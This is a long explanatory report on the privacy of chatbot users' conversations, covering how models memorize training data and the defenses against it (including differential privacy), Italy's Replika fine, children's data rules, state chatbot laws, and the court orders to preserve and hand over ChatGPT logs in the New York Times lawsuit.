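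*Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports that rewarding Qwen3-8B for correct answers to unrelated factual questions made memorized personal data easier to extract. A model that showed no leaks when a company tested it could therefore start leaking after its next update.

### Defenses and what they cost

The simplest defense is to remove duplicates from the training data. This works fairly well against memorization of text copied many times, though the 2022 study found some memorization of text with only a few copies. It does little to protect a person who repeatedly tells a chatbot about the same assault, because each telling uses different words and the software may not treat them as duplicates.

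Companies can also scrub identifiers before training. Anthropic's filtering of sensitive data is a defense of this kind. In their study of medical and legal conversations, Furukawa and Oprea tested Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used scrubbing tool. It caught most email addresses but missed nearly half of the places, and it sometimes mistook a dose of medication for a date of birth. Models trained on the scrubbed conversations also learned to write placeholders. When a task needed the user's details, such as editing an email to a doctor, only 64% of the medical replies were free of placeholders, compared with 100% without scrubbing. Even when scrubbing works, a relative or former partner might recognize the story without a name, and the risk of re-identification is greater when someone has the full logs.

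Output filters check a model's answers before the user sees them. They cost little and need no retraining, but the model still has the text memorized, so filters offer no protection if the weights leak or the company releases them. A filter that blocks only exact copies will also miss paraphrases, as Barbero and colleagues' comparison of wording and meaning suggests.

A company can also train a model to withhold personal details. Szep and colleagues did this by rewarding versions of the hospital letters with the names masked. In a model with 8 billion weights, the number of different names extracted over 32 attempts per prompt fell from 58 to 7, with little loss of quality. The model may still have the names memorized, though, and they could resurface.

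#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these defenses that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much one record can change the trained model. During training, the developer caps the influence of each example and adds random noise to every update. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in a single record, M the training procedure, and S any set of possible results. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

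Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Any result would be almost as likely without your record in the data as with it. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much the likelihood can differ. At ε = 0 the record makes no difference, at ε = 1 it can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, and at ε = 8 about 3,000 times. The δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails, often one in 100,000 or less.

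The guarantee of differential privacy depends on what counts as a record, which for language models is usually a stretch of text, such as one message or one conversation. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (2024) points out that people who contribute more records get weaker protection under this definition.

If a woman tells a chatbot about the same rape in 50 different chats, the training sets with and without those chats differ by 50 records. Removing one record can change the odds by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing all 50 can change them by a factor of up to e^(50ε). The limit for her story is therefore 50ε, and δ grows more than 50-fold.

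Suppose that ε is 1 and that, without her chats, the model would have a one-in-a-million chance of producing her story. If she told it once, the guarantee would keep that chance below about three in a million, plus δ. If she told it 50 times, the formula would allow the chance to grow by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. That puts the limit far above 100%, so the guarantee rules out nothing, although the actual leak may still be tiny. People who return to a chatbot night after night get the weakest guarantee, and they are probably among those who need it most.

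User-level differential privacy solves this by counting everything one person contributes as a single record. Everyone gets the same protection, but hiding 50 chats takes more noise than hiding one, unless the company limits how many chats it uses from each person.

Even user-level protection covers only the person who wrote the text. If a mother, a father and a brother all tell a chatbot about the same girl's eating disorder, each has a separate guarantee. Szep and colleagues make this point about hospital records, where different patients' files can mention the same name.

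With ε = 6, their model's most likely continuation of the plain prompt was never the correct name, but over 32 random attempts per prompt it still produced 44 different correct names, about as many as the model trained without differential privacy (46). Its score on the follow-up plans fell only from 0.72 to 0.70. On a much smaller set of about 2,500 pathology reports, the score for a different task fell from 0.86 to 0.55. Differential privacy hides each person among the others in the dataset, so it works worst for small, specialized datasets, which counseling transcripts often are.

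*Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* (2026) uses federated learning, in which institutions train a shared model without handing over their conversations, to address the shortage of data. It also adds noise to make the conversations harder to reconstruct.

The best-known recent model trained with differential privacy from start to finish is Google's VaultGemma, which has a billion weights. *VaultGemma* (2025) warns that using differential privacy only in fine-tuning can create a false sense of security, because the pre-training data stays exposed. This matters less for chatbot users, since their chats mostly enter after pre-training, and a company could protect those chats without rebuilding the whole model.

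VaultGemma still lags behind ordinary models in factual accuracy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) checked the factual claims in texts written by several models. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2% and the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 51.9%. On science, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, about level with the much older GPT-2, and Gemma 3 scored 50.4%. Private training may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma learned from the same mix of data as the earlier Gemma 2 models.

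### Could a stranger recover one person's confession?

A stranger is very unlikely to be able to extract a story that someone has told once or twice to a major chatbot. The chat is a tiny part of the training data, the company has probably removed at least some of the identifiers, and the stranger has no access to the weights. The studies that recovered the most relied on small training sets, repeated text, or an attacker with unusual access. None of them extracted a real customer's intimate conversation from a deployed chatbot.

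A stranger would also struggle to know whether they had extracted real data. The researchers could check their results against the training data, but a stranger who asks a chatbot about a named person's secrets may get a convincing story that is entirely invented. Such a story could still hurt the person, even though it isn't a leak of their data.

The risk is higher for people who retell a distinctive story many times, and for users of a small counseling app that fine-tunes an open model on a few thousand conversations and then publishes the weights. An abusive former partner who knows the names, dates and half the story is also a more capable attacker than a stranger. These risks are hard to quantify because larger models memorize more, and the experiments on post-training data mostly used models far smaller than the ones people confide in. Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty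 by planting invented confessions in their training data and publishing how strongly the models memorized them.

Chats leak much more often in simpler ways that don't require attacking a model. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found 21 chatbot platforms that sent conversation titles to outside trackers, and nine that sent users' prompts word for word. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) cites a report that 370,000 conversations with xAI's Grok had been exposed on Google.

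## Children's chats: Replika, Character.AI and the rules on minors' data

Children's chats raise the same questions about consent and storage as adults' chats, and children also often use chatbots meant for adults. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, dealt with this problem in February 2023, when it blocked Replika, a companion chatbot made by the San Francisco company Luka.

### Italy's action against Replika

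Replika gives the user a virtual companion that can act as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. Its developer, Luka, presented it as a way to calm anxiety and improve mood, and used people's interactions with it to refine the underlying model. After press reports and some checks of its own, Italy's data protection authority, Garante privacy, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The decision that closed the case, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), gives the reasons for the order. Luka said Replika was for adults only, but anyone could sign up with a name, an email address and a gender. Nothing blocked users who said they were minors, and the chatbot's replies could be sexually explicit.

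Luka cut off access from Italy. In June 2023 the authority agreed to suspend the block if Luka met six conditions, including an age check at registration, a clear privacy policy and an easy way for users to object or have their data deleted.

The fine came almost two years later and was 5 million euros, according to Garante privacy's *AI* (2025), a press release of May 19, 2025. It covered the service as it stood on February 2, 2023, the day of the block. Luka never answered the formal charges.

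The first violation concerned legal basis. The GDPR requires a company to identify a lawful ground, such as consent or a contract, for each way it uses personal data. In Replika's privacy policy, Luka mentioned several grounds without specifying which use each one covered, and it gave none for training the model. Luka later told the authority that it relied on its contract with users for the conversations and on legitimate interest for the training. It couldn't show that it had decided this before the block, because its impact assessment was undated.

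Luka also explained how it used chats for training. Users could react to a reply with labels such as "love", "funny" or "meaningless", and rate a conversation as happy, neutral or sad. The company combined these ratings with "snippets", small parts of the conversation that gave them context. It removed names and contact details, shuffled the snippets and used them to fine-tune the model. If a user marked an intimate reply with "love", part of the conversation could therefore become training data.

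Luka says none of this used personal data. That seems inconsistent with its claim of legitimate interest, which a company needs only when it processes personal data. Turning a private chat into a de-identified snippet is itself a use of that chat.

Luka argued, even more boldly, that users who volunteer sensitive information in a chat give the explicit consent that Article 9 of the GDPR requires. On this view, a girl who tells Replika about her eating disorder consents to the use of that information by mentioning it. The authority cited Article 9 when it blocked the service but dropped it from the formal charges in 2024, so it did not rule on the argument in its decision. Nor did it decide whether a contract or legitimate interest can justify post-training on people's chats. It moved that question to a separate inquiry, in which it asked Luka what data the company had trained on, how it had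 assessed the risks and whether it had anonymized anything.

The second violation concerned transparency. The privacy policy was available only in English, gave no retention period and was misleading about data transfers to the US. The third concerned age checks. Unusually, the authority treated their absence as a breach of data minimization, the rule that a company may collect only the data it needs. A service for adults doesn't need children's data, so Luka should not have collected data from any child who used it.

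The authority rejected one of its own charges, that Luka had broken the rules on children's consent. Replika was not offered to minors, so Luka did not have to find a legal basis for processing their data. A company that bans children on paper can thus avoid the rules on their consent, though it then has to enforce the ban. Luka was still doing this badly when the authority tested the app again for the 2025 decision:

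- After signing up with a false birth date, a child could enter the real one in the profile and keep the account.
- A refused user was supposed to wait 24 hours before trying again, but could get around this with a private browser window and a different email address.
- The software asked users to confirm their age only when they stated unambiguously that they were under 18, and missed other clear signs.

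The authority gave Luka 30 days to fix these faults and the remaining problems in the privacy policy. Luka challenged the decision in court, and the authority's published versions of it carry a note that the appeal is pending.

A ruling on ChatGPT bears on Luka's chances. In November 2024 the same authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros, partly for failing to check users' ages. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled that fine in March 2026 on grounds of jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority of the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment leads cross-border cases. Ireland's authority recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, a few weeks after the Italian proceedings began, and the judge held that Italy should then have handed over the case. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't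 even close* (2026) notes that the court did not rule on the alleged privacy violations.

Luka would probably struggle to win on the same ground. It claimed an establishment in the Netherlands, where it said some of its decision-makers worked, but it gave the authority no company name or address, and its terms described a Delaware company operating in San Francisco.

### Character.AI and the Federal Trade Commission

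Character.AI, a US service on which people chat with invented characters, allowed teenagers to join from the age of 13. Its terms gave the company a perpetual, irrevocable license to store, modify and use what users typed, whether they were teenagers or adults. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that advises families on technology, criticized these terms in 2025 because teenagers may later regret disclosures they no longer control.

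In August 2025, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation into Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. He argued that chatbots posing as mental health tools told users their conversations were confidential, while the terms of service let the companies log those conversations and use them for advertising and product development. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026 over harm to children.

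In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for users under 18 by November 25, and limited them to two hours a day until then. This is one of the strictest limits any large chatbot company has set for teenagers. It prevents them from adding new confessions, but it does not by itself delete the years of chats already stored or change the models already trained on them.

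The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, started a wider inquiry in September 2025 by sending orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character.AI's parent company, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, enforce their age limits and make money from engagement. It also asked how they use or share personal information from people's conversations, which covers both training and advertising.

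The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Companies must respond, but the studies can be slow. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024, nearly four years later.

### The children's privacy rule stops at 13

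The main US law on children's data is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). It applies to online services aimed at children under 13, and to other services whose operators actually know a user is under 13. Operators must tell parents what data they collect and get "verifiable parental consent" before collecting it, using a method reasonably designed to ensure that the person agreeing is the parent. They can use a payment card transaction or a signed form, but not just a ticked box.

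In 2025 the FTC amended the rule that implements the Act, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies now need separate parental consent before they disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC explained that disclosing the data to train or develop AI is not integral. A parent can therefore let a child use a storytelling chatbot and still refuse to have the conversations passed to an outside AI developer. Parents have less control when the chatbot's own maker does the training, because the separate consent covers only disclosure to others. The maker must still describe this use to parents and get their general consent.

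The amended rule also prohibits companies from keeping children's data indefinitely or for longer than they reasonably need it for the purpose they collected it for. They must publish a written policy with a time limit for deletion. The FTC enforced an earlier version of this principle in 2023, when Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over its Alexa voice assistant. The agency said that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely and had failed to honor parents' requests to delete them.

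COPPA is weak for general chatbots because a company has few duties unless it actually knows that a user is under 13. Most of these chatbots ban younger children in their terms, but the law gives companies an incentive not to check closely whether children use them anyway.

COPPA's protection ends when a child turns 13, and federal law then lets the teenager accept the same default settings as an adult. Most of the developers that King and colleagues studied appeared to train on children's chats. The parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025 include a switch that takes a teenager's chats out of training, so those chats are available for training unless the teenager or a parent opts out.

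### What teenagers tell companion bots

Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May of that year. It defined AI companions as digital friends or characters designed for conversations that feel personal. Of the teenagers surveyed, 72% had used one at least once and 52% were regular users.

Among the users, 24% had shared personal or private information, and 33% had chosen to discuss something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a person. Combined with the 72%, the first figure means that about one American teenager in six has given private information to a companion bot. But the wording covered real names and locations as well as personal secrets, so a teenager who told a character their first name counts the same as one who described being abused. The second figure is probably more relevant here, although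 it does not show what the serious matters were.

McBain and colleagues (2025) asked 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 a narrower question, whether they had used generative AI for advice when feeling sad, angry or nervous. About 13% said they had. This is well above Dolan's figure for secondary school students in England, but McBain's sample included young adults, who use chatbots this way more often. Both studies rely on what young people were willing to report.

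### How far the state laws fill the gap

One version of Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts 98 chatbot bills in 34 US states, and a newer version from the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) counts nearly 126 in 37. By June 2026, 11 states had passed laws on consumer-facing chatbots, according to IAPP's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (2026), and Hawaii's was awaiting the governor's signature. Gluck and Fryc, who count more broadly, list 16 enacted laws in 15 states.

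These laws mostly regulate what a chatbot says to a teenager. The 12 laws that IAPP compares typically require companies to tell all users that the chatbot is an AI and to respond properly to talk of self-harm. For minors, companies must typically also repeat the disclosure more often, restrict sexual content and avoid certain manipulative ways of keeping them talking. California's SB 243, for example, requires a reminder every three hours for minors. Maine's law appears narrower, as the only requirement Gluck and Fryc mark for it is telling users they are not talking to a human.

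What happens to the chat afterward gets much less attention. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) describes proposals that range from encryption to a ban on selling chat logs, and says that only a smaller subset would restrict the use of minors' data for AI training. It names Tennessee, Virginia and Vermont as states with such proposals. None of the enacted chatbot laws that Gluck and Fryc list are from those three states.

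Michigan's SB 760, which had passed one chamber when the Future of Privacy Forum listed it, would go further than most. It would limit training as well as the collection and sharing of data, and it would require age checks. The attorney general and private individuals could enforce it. Utah's HB 452 is already law and, according to Gluck and Fryc, restricts sharing chat logs for advertising. However, it covers mental health chatbots, and a teenager is more likely to confide in a general one.

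Congress may eventually set a national standard. Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act had passed a Senate committee when Gluck and Fryc listed it. The House had passed the KIDS Act, a package that, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, includes mental health safeguards and mandatory breaks after three hours of continuous use. But Inside Privacy's *State and Federal Developments in Minors' Privacy in 2026* (2026) found that the two chambers still differed significantly on online safety.

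Companies are also trying to shape the state laws. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that they have tried to write rules that exempt some of their key products. The article pictures Cynthia Montoya, whose daughter Juliana began using AI chatbots at 13, when she was already too old to be covered by COPPA, and died by suicide within a year.

### Reading chats to find out who is a child

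A company that wants to protect minors has to know which of its users are minors. Users can easily enter a false birth date, as the Replika tests showed, so regulators and companies have turned to the conversations for signs of a user's age.

In 2023 the Italian authority suggested that Luka analyze users' language and shut out those who turned out to be minors, and in 2025 it counted the weakness of that analysis as a violation. Such analysis could be defended as data minimization, because software that detects a 12-year-old in the first few messages can prevent months of further collection. This defense seems right for a service that bans minors altogether. It is less convincing for a service that lets teenagers stay, because the software continues to analyze their messages.

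OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT in January 2026. Its model estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as how old the account is, the times of day it is used, usage patterns over time and the age the user gave. Accounts that appear to belong to minors get stricter content settings. An adult misjudged as a minor must prove their age by sending a selfie to Persona, an outside company, to restore their previous settings. Anthropic, which requires users to be at least 18, uses software to flag chats in which someone says they are a minor.

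OpenAI's method looks less intrusive than language analysis because behavior such as login times reveals less than the text of a chat. But any such system creates new data about the user by guessing their age, and it has to be trained to recognize how children use the service. The most useful training examples would come from children's own accounts.

Self-harm rules also push companies to read more of users' chats. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that state laws increasingly require companies to detect suicidal thoughts in users' messages and respond, typically by referring people to crisis hotlines or passing the case to human moderators. A state can therefore require more privacy for teenagers and more reading of their chats in the same year.

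In February 2026 the FTC said it would not enforce COPPA against services that collect children's data without parental consent solely to determine a user's age, as long as they use the data for nothing else and delete it promptly. This is sensible for selfies and identity documents, but harder to apply to chats, which companies already store for other reasons.

### When the chat is about the parent

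Most of these rules assume that parents are on the child's side. That is usually true, but some children turn to a chatbot because of what a parent is doing to them.

COPPA handles children's disclosures of abuse badly. A parent must consent before an 11-year-old can use the service, and can later ask to see the personal information it has collected from the child. If the child has written about being hit by their father, the father can request those messages. The rule lets a company collect contact details without prior consent to protect a child's safety, but this narrow exception does not make the chats confidential.

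European law addresses the problem more clearly. The GDPR's preamble says that parental consent should not be necessary for preventive or counseling services offered directly to a child. A children's helpline fits that description, but a general chatbot probably doesn't, even if a child confides in it. In the UK, the data protection regulator's code for children's services says that if a service lets parents monitor a child, it should give the child an obvious sign when they are doing so, which at least lets a teenager decide what to type.

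Character.AI introduced a weekly email in 2025 that shows parents how much time their teenager spends on the service and which characters they talk to most, but not the conversations. Even so, a single character's name may be enough to reveal that a boy is gay.

OpenAI announced its parental controls a week after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. A parent and teenager must both agree to link their accounts. The parent may then get alerts but cannot read the chats, and is notified if the teenager unlinks the accounts. OpenAI has also said it may contact the authorities if it cannot reach the parents of a minor in imminent danger. It had said it was not contacting them about adults at risk of suicide.

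Withholding the transcript protects a teenager who is gay or pregnant and whose parents don't know. It does less for one whose parent is violent, because the alert itself starts a conversation at home that the child may not be able to control. Reviewers could hold back an alert when the chat suggests abuse, but they would have to read enough of the chat to notice, and would sometimes miss abuse or suspect it wrongly. Letting teenagers choose an aunt or a teacher to receive alerts, as adults can choose a trusted contact, would avoid some of these cases, but the company would then tell another adult about a child's crisis without the parents knowing.

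## The New York Times case: keeping and handing over ChatGPT logs

For more than four months in 2025, deleting a ChatGPT conversation did not fully work, because a federal judge had ordered OpenAI to keep the chats that users deleted. This weakened the simplest protection for users who regretted what they had typed. The order came in a copyright lawsuit, and almost none of those users were parties to it.

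The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they copied millions of its articles without permission to build their AI. Other publishers and authors brought similar suits, and a federal court in Manhattan is handling 16 of them together, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang oversees discovery, and District Judge Sidney Stein hears objections to her rulings.

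The publishers want chat logs, which the court calls "output logs", to show how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles or gives people a substitute for them. OpenAI relies on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. It argues in part that people mostly use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to news.

### Keeping what users had deleted

On May 13, 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep, and store separately, every output log that it would otherwise have deleted from then on. The publishers had argued that OpenAI's routine deletions were destroying evidence. OpenAI had replied that it could not keep only the chats that mentioned their work, so the order covered chats on every subject. If a user deleted a conversation about an abortion, it disappeared from their history, but OpenAI had to keep a copy.

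OpenAI objected, and Judge Stein upheld the order at a hearing on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he found it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they have used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That is plausible for someone who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall, but the order also covered people who had described a suicidal night and deleted the chat for other reasons.

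One user, named Hunt, tried to object. *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users* reports that Judge Wang denied the motion mainly because users' constitutional and contractual privacy rights were a side issue in a copyright case. She also rejected the idea that she had set up mass surveillance, saying, "The judiciary is not a law enforcement agency." Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned in the same article that the police and private litigants would soon ask OpenAI for people's chat histories.

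OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended by agreement, effective September 26, under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), issued in October. OpenAI must still keep what it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) gives the disputed period as April to September 2025. That period probably starts before the order because OpenAI takes up to 30 days to clear a deleted chat, so some chats deleted in April still existed in mid-May.

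An American who deleted a chat in July 2025 should therefore assume that OpenAI still has a copy, though it may not. In a motion for sanctions, the publishers allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the order, including more than a million that they had already selected as evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2026). Judge Wang said in February 2026 that there was "an ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had complied. OpenAI disputes the publishers' account, and users have no way to check it.

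### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

The dispute then moved from keeping chats to handing them over. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI writes that the Times demanded 1.4 billion private conversations in May 2025. In court, OpenAI (2025) was more careful, describing a proposed sampling method that would have taken in more than 1.4 billion logs.

In June OpenAI offered a sample of up to 20 million conversations. The publishers asked the court for 120 million in July, then accepted 20 million while reserving the right to seek more. The conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, drawn only from consumer accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample excluded business and university accounts, as well as companies that use OpenAI's models through the API.

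By October the publishers and OpenAI disagreed about the terms of their agreement. The publishers expected to receive all 20 million conversations. OpenAI said it had only promised to prepare them for searching, and proposed to hand over those it found with search terms or n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that also appear in an article. For the rest, it offered statistics from classifiers instead of the conversations themselves.

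Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over the whole sample in a ruling dated November 7 and refused to reconsider on December 3. The next day she ordered OpenAI to give the same conversations to the authors suing it, which extended access to another set of lawyers and experts. Judge Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026.

#### The 99.99% figure

OpenAI's most quoted objection is that at least 99.99% of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the case. That figure comes from the publishers' expert. When the publishers were arguing for a bigger sample, the expert estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million, contained the output they were looking for.

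The News Plaintiffs (2025) said it was "simply false" that they had conceded the rest of the logs were irrelevant. They cited OpenAI's research, which found that 14% to 24% of ChatGPT use was people looking for the kind of information the plaintiffs publish. OpenAI (2025) replied that this category also includes questions such as how to poach an egg.

OpenAI's figure of 99.99% overstates how many of the chats were irrelevant to the claims, because it treats only chats that reproduce the publishers' work as relevant. ChatGPT can also draw readers away from a newspaper by summarizing an election without copying a sentence. Even by the publishers' higher figure, about three-quarters of the sample had no connection to news.

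#### Anthropic's five million chats

The other precedent was a lawsuit by Concord and other music publishers, in which Anthropic handed over a sample of five million prompts and answers without filtering them for relevance. Judge Wang asked in November why that case was not a useful guide.

OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered the whole sample voluntarily, so the judge in that case never had to weigh users' privacy against the request. This seems right, but OpenAI had weakened its position in May, when its lawyer told Judge Wang that the Anthropic case was the "most pertinent and relevant" one for deciding how large a sample should be. The publishers also pointed out that the same law firm represented both OpenAI and Anthropic.

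A concession by Anthropic's lawyers had become an argument for disclosing ChatGPT users' conversations. The two samples differ in size by more than the headline numbers suggest, because Anthropic's consisted of single exchanges, while each of OpenAI's 20 million conversations can contain dozens of exchanges. Claude users had no more say in Anthropic's offer than ChatGPT users had in Judge Wang's order.

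### Relevance, proportionality and privacy

US federal courts decide what a party must hand over under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The material must be relevant to a claim or a defense, and the request must be proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, a court considers:

- how important the issues are and how much money is at stake;
- which side has access to the information, and what resources each side has;
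- how much the material would help to resolve the dispute;
- whether the burden or expense outweighs the likely benefit.

Privacy isn't on the list, so judges tend to count it as part of the burden.

Judge Wang found all 20 million conversations relevant. Those that reproduced articles bore on the publishers' claims, and the rest, including any about a failing marriage, were relevant to OpenAI's defense because OpenAI had argued that people mostly use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to news.

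She called users' privacy interests "sincere" but found the burden on them minimal because of three safeguards. The sample was a small fraction of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI holds, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order already limited who could see evidence in the case and what they could do with it. Under that order, only a limited group of people who have accepted strict confidentiality rules can see the most sensitive material. Ars Technica reported that the publishers' side can search the logs but can't copy or print anything that isn't directly relevant.

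Judge Stein could overturn the magistrate judge's discovery ruling only if it was clearly wrong or contrary to law. He found that she had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests against the relevance of the documents", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He also held that no case required a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

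OpenAI's best precedent was *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 insider-trading case. In it, a federal appeals court threw out an order to hand over thousands of wiretapped calls without first separating the relevant ones, because hundreds of innocent people were on the recordings. The court also considered a protective order insufficient, since the other side would still hear the calls.

According to the law blog Data Privacy and Security Insider, Judge Stein distinguished that case because investigators had recorded the calls secretly and perhaps illegally. ChatGPT users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, and nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully store them. Judge Rakoff soon relied on this reasoning when he ruled that a defendant's chats with Claude were not confidential.

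The distinction explains why a wiretap is worse. It is less convincing about what users had agreed to, since sharing something with a chatbot company is not the same as volunteering it to a newspaper's lawyers. But American courts have long let litigants obtain records that people gave to a bank or an employer for other purposes, so the result was not surprising.

The main question is whether OpenAI's filtering proposal would have been good enough. It would have kept the conversations of almost everyone in the sample from being handed over, and classifiers can probably show how much of ChatGPT's use concerns relationships or code without anyone reading a conversation. But the publishers would have had to rely on OpenAI's tools to find evidence against OpenAI, and could not have checked what those tools missed. In their 2026 motion, they accuse OpenAI of hiding for two years that it could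 search its logs for their articles. If that is true, they were right not to trust a filtered set.

#### People who were not in the room

The users had no lawyer in the case. OpenAI argued for their privacy, but it also had its own interest in keeping the logs from the publishers. The publishers called the privacy argument a "pretext", though OpenAI could have had both motives.

OpenAI pointed out that Judge Wang had protected the Times better than she protected these users. She had refused the company's request for the newspaper's 82,150 logs from an internal tool that runs on OpenAI's models. The Times had invoked reporters' privilege, which protects journalists' confidential sources. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a rape has no comparable privilege, and these users were not in court to claim one.

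How many such people might there be? If Chatterji and colleagues' 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection applies to the sample, it contains this many conversations on those subjects:

20,000,000 × 0.019 = 380,000

This estimate assumes that the share of conversations equals the share of messages, which is what the researchers measured. It also assumes that the share stayed the same throughout the two years, which is a guess for most of the period because their data began only in May 2024. If the true share were half as large, the sample would still include 190,000 such conversations. With 380,000, the publishers would receive roughly 300 to 1,900 intimate conversations for each one that their own expert expected to contain the output they wanted.

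Any single conversation was unlikely to be in the sample. OpenAI holds tens of billions of logs, and if the total was 40 billion, each had a one-in-2,000 chance of selection. But at that rate, someone who had 500 conversations in those two years would have had about a 22% chance (1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^500) that at least one was selected.

### Nineteen billion redactions, then 88 million more chats

OpenAI delivered the sample on December 15, 2025. It had warned in November that it would strengthen its de-identification if it had to hand over everything, and it did. According to the publishers' 2026 motion, an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Judge Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per log, which she called "mind boggling", and called the data "unusable". On January 22, a week before the end of fact discovery, OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions. The publishers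 complain that it still masks many names and web addresses they need.

She had counted de-identification as a reason to allow handing over the chats, but very thorough de-identification made them useless as evidence. The publishers ended up with a version that is a compromise between protecting privacy and preserving evidence. Users can't tell how much of their stories remains in it, because nobody outside the case can see the logs.

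On March 9, 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more logs, from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted books and articles (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) described these logs as recently discovered and anonymous. The parties were to discuss privacy protections in a confidential settlement conference, so the public does not know what they agreed.

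According to the publishers' motion, these logs came from a set of 78 million conversations that OpenAI had collected and de-identified by June 2023, and another set of 10 million. OpenAI used such data in an internal project to measure how often ChatGPT reproduced copyrighted text. Deleting one of those chats in 2024 probably didn't remove it from this collection, since OpenAI exempts de-identified chats from deletion.

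In May 2026, OpenAI told the publishers that since April 2025 the 78 million conversations had been on the machine it set up for their inspections. The publishers may therefore have had access to them, without knowing it, during the months when OpenAI was campaigning publicly to keep 20 million conversations from the Times. Users had heard only about those 20 million.

The publishers filed their sanctions motion on July 9. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes Steven Lieberman, a lawyer for the Daily News, accusing the company of "hiding and destroying evidence". Among other things, the publishers want to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations, arguing that its deletions and substitutions skewed the sample. They would still use individual chats to show how ChatGPT works. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to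 ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded in August that the publishers were seeking an "end run around proving their case".

If the publishers win that point, the court will have exposed millions of conversations to build a representative sample that one side is not allowed to use as representative. In early November both sides were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, in which a judge decides issues without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

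### What de-identification leaves in

OpenAI told the court in two sworn declarations that its ordinary de-identification is not designed to remove private information that does not directly identify someone, such as medical details. The strengthened version was meant to remove more.

Replacing every name in a ChatGPT log with a placeholder can still leave the user recognizable. In an invented example, a nurse writes to ChatGPT over one long night. She works the late shift at the only hospital in a small town and has twin boys, one of whom had heart surgery last spring. Her husband, a sheriff's deputy, broke her wrist in March, and she told her colleagues it was a skiing accident. Anyone who works at that hospital would recognize her from these details. Removing the job, the twins, the surgery and the wrist would protect her but leave very little of the conversation.

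The standard example of this problem is AOL's 2006 release of search records. The company published the searches of 650,000 people without their names, and two reporters identified one of them from what she had searched for. OpenAI reminded the court that the reporters worked for the New York Times.

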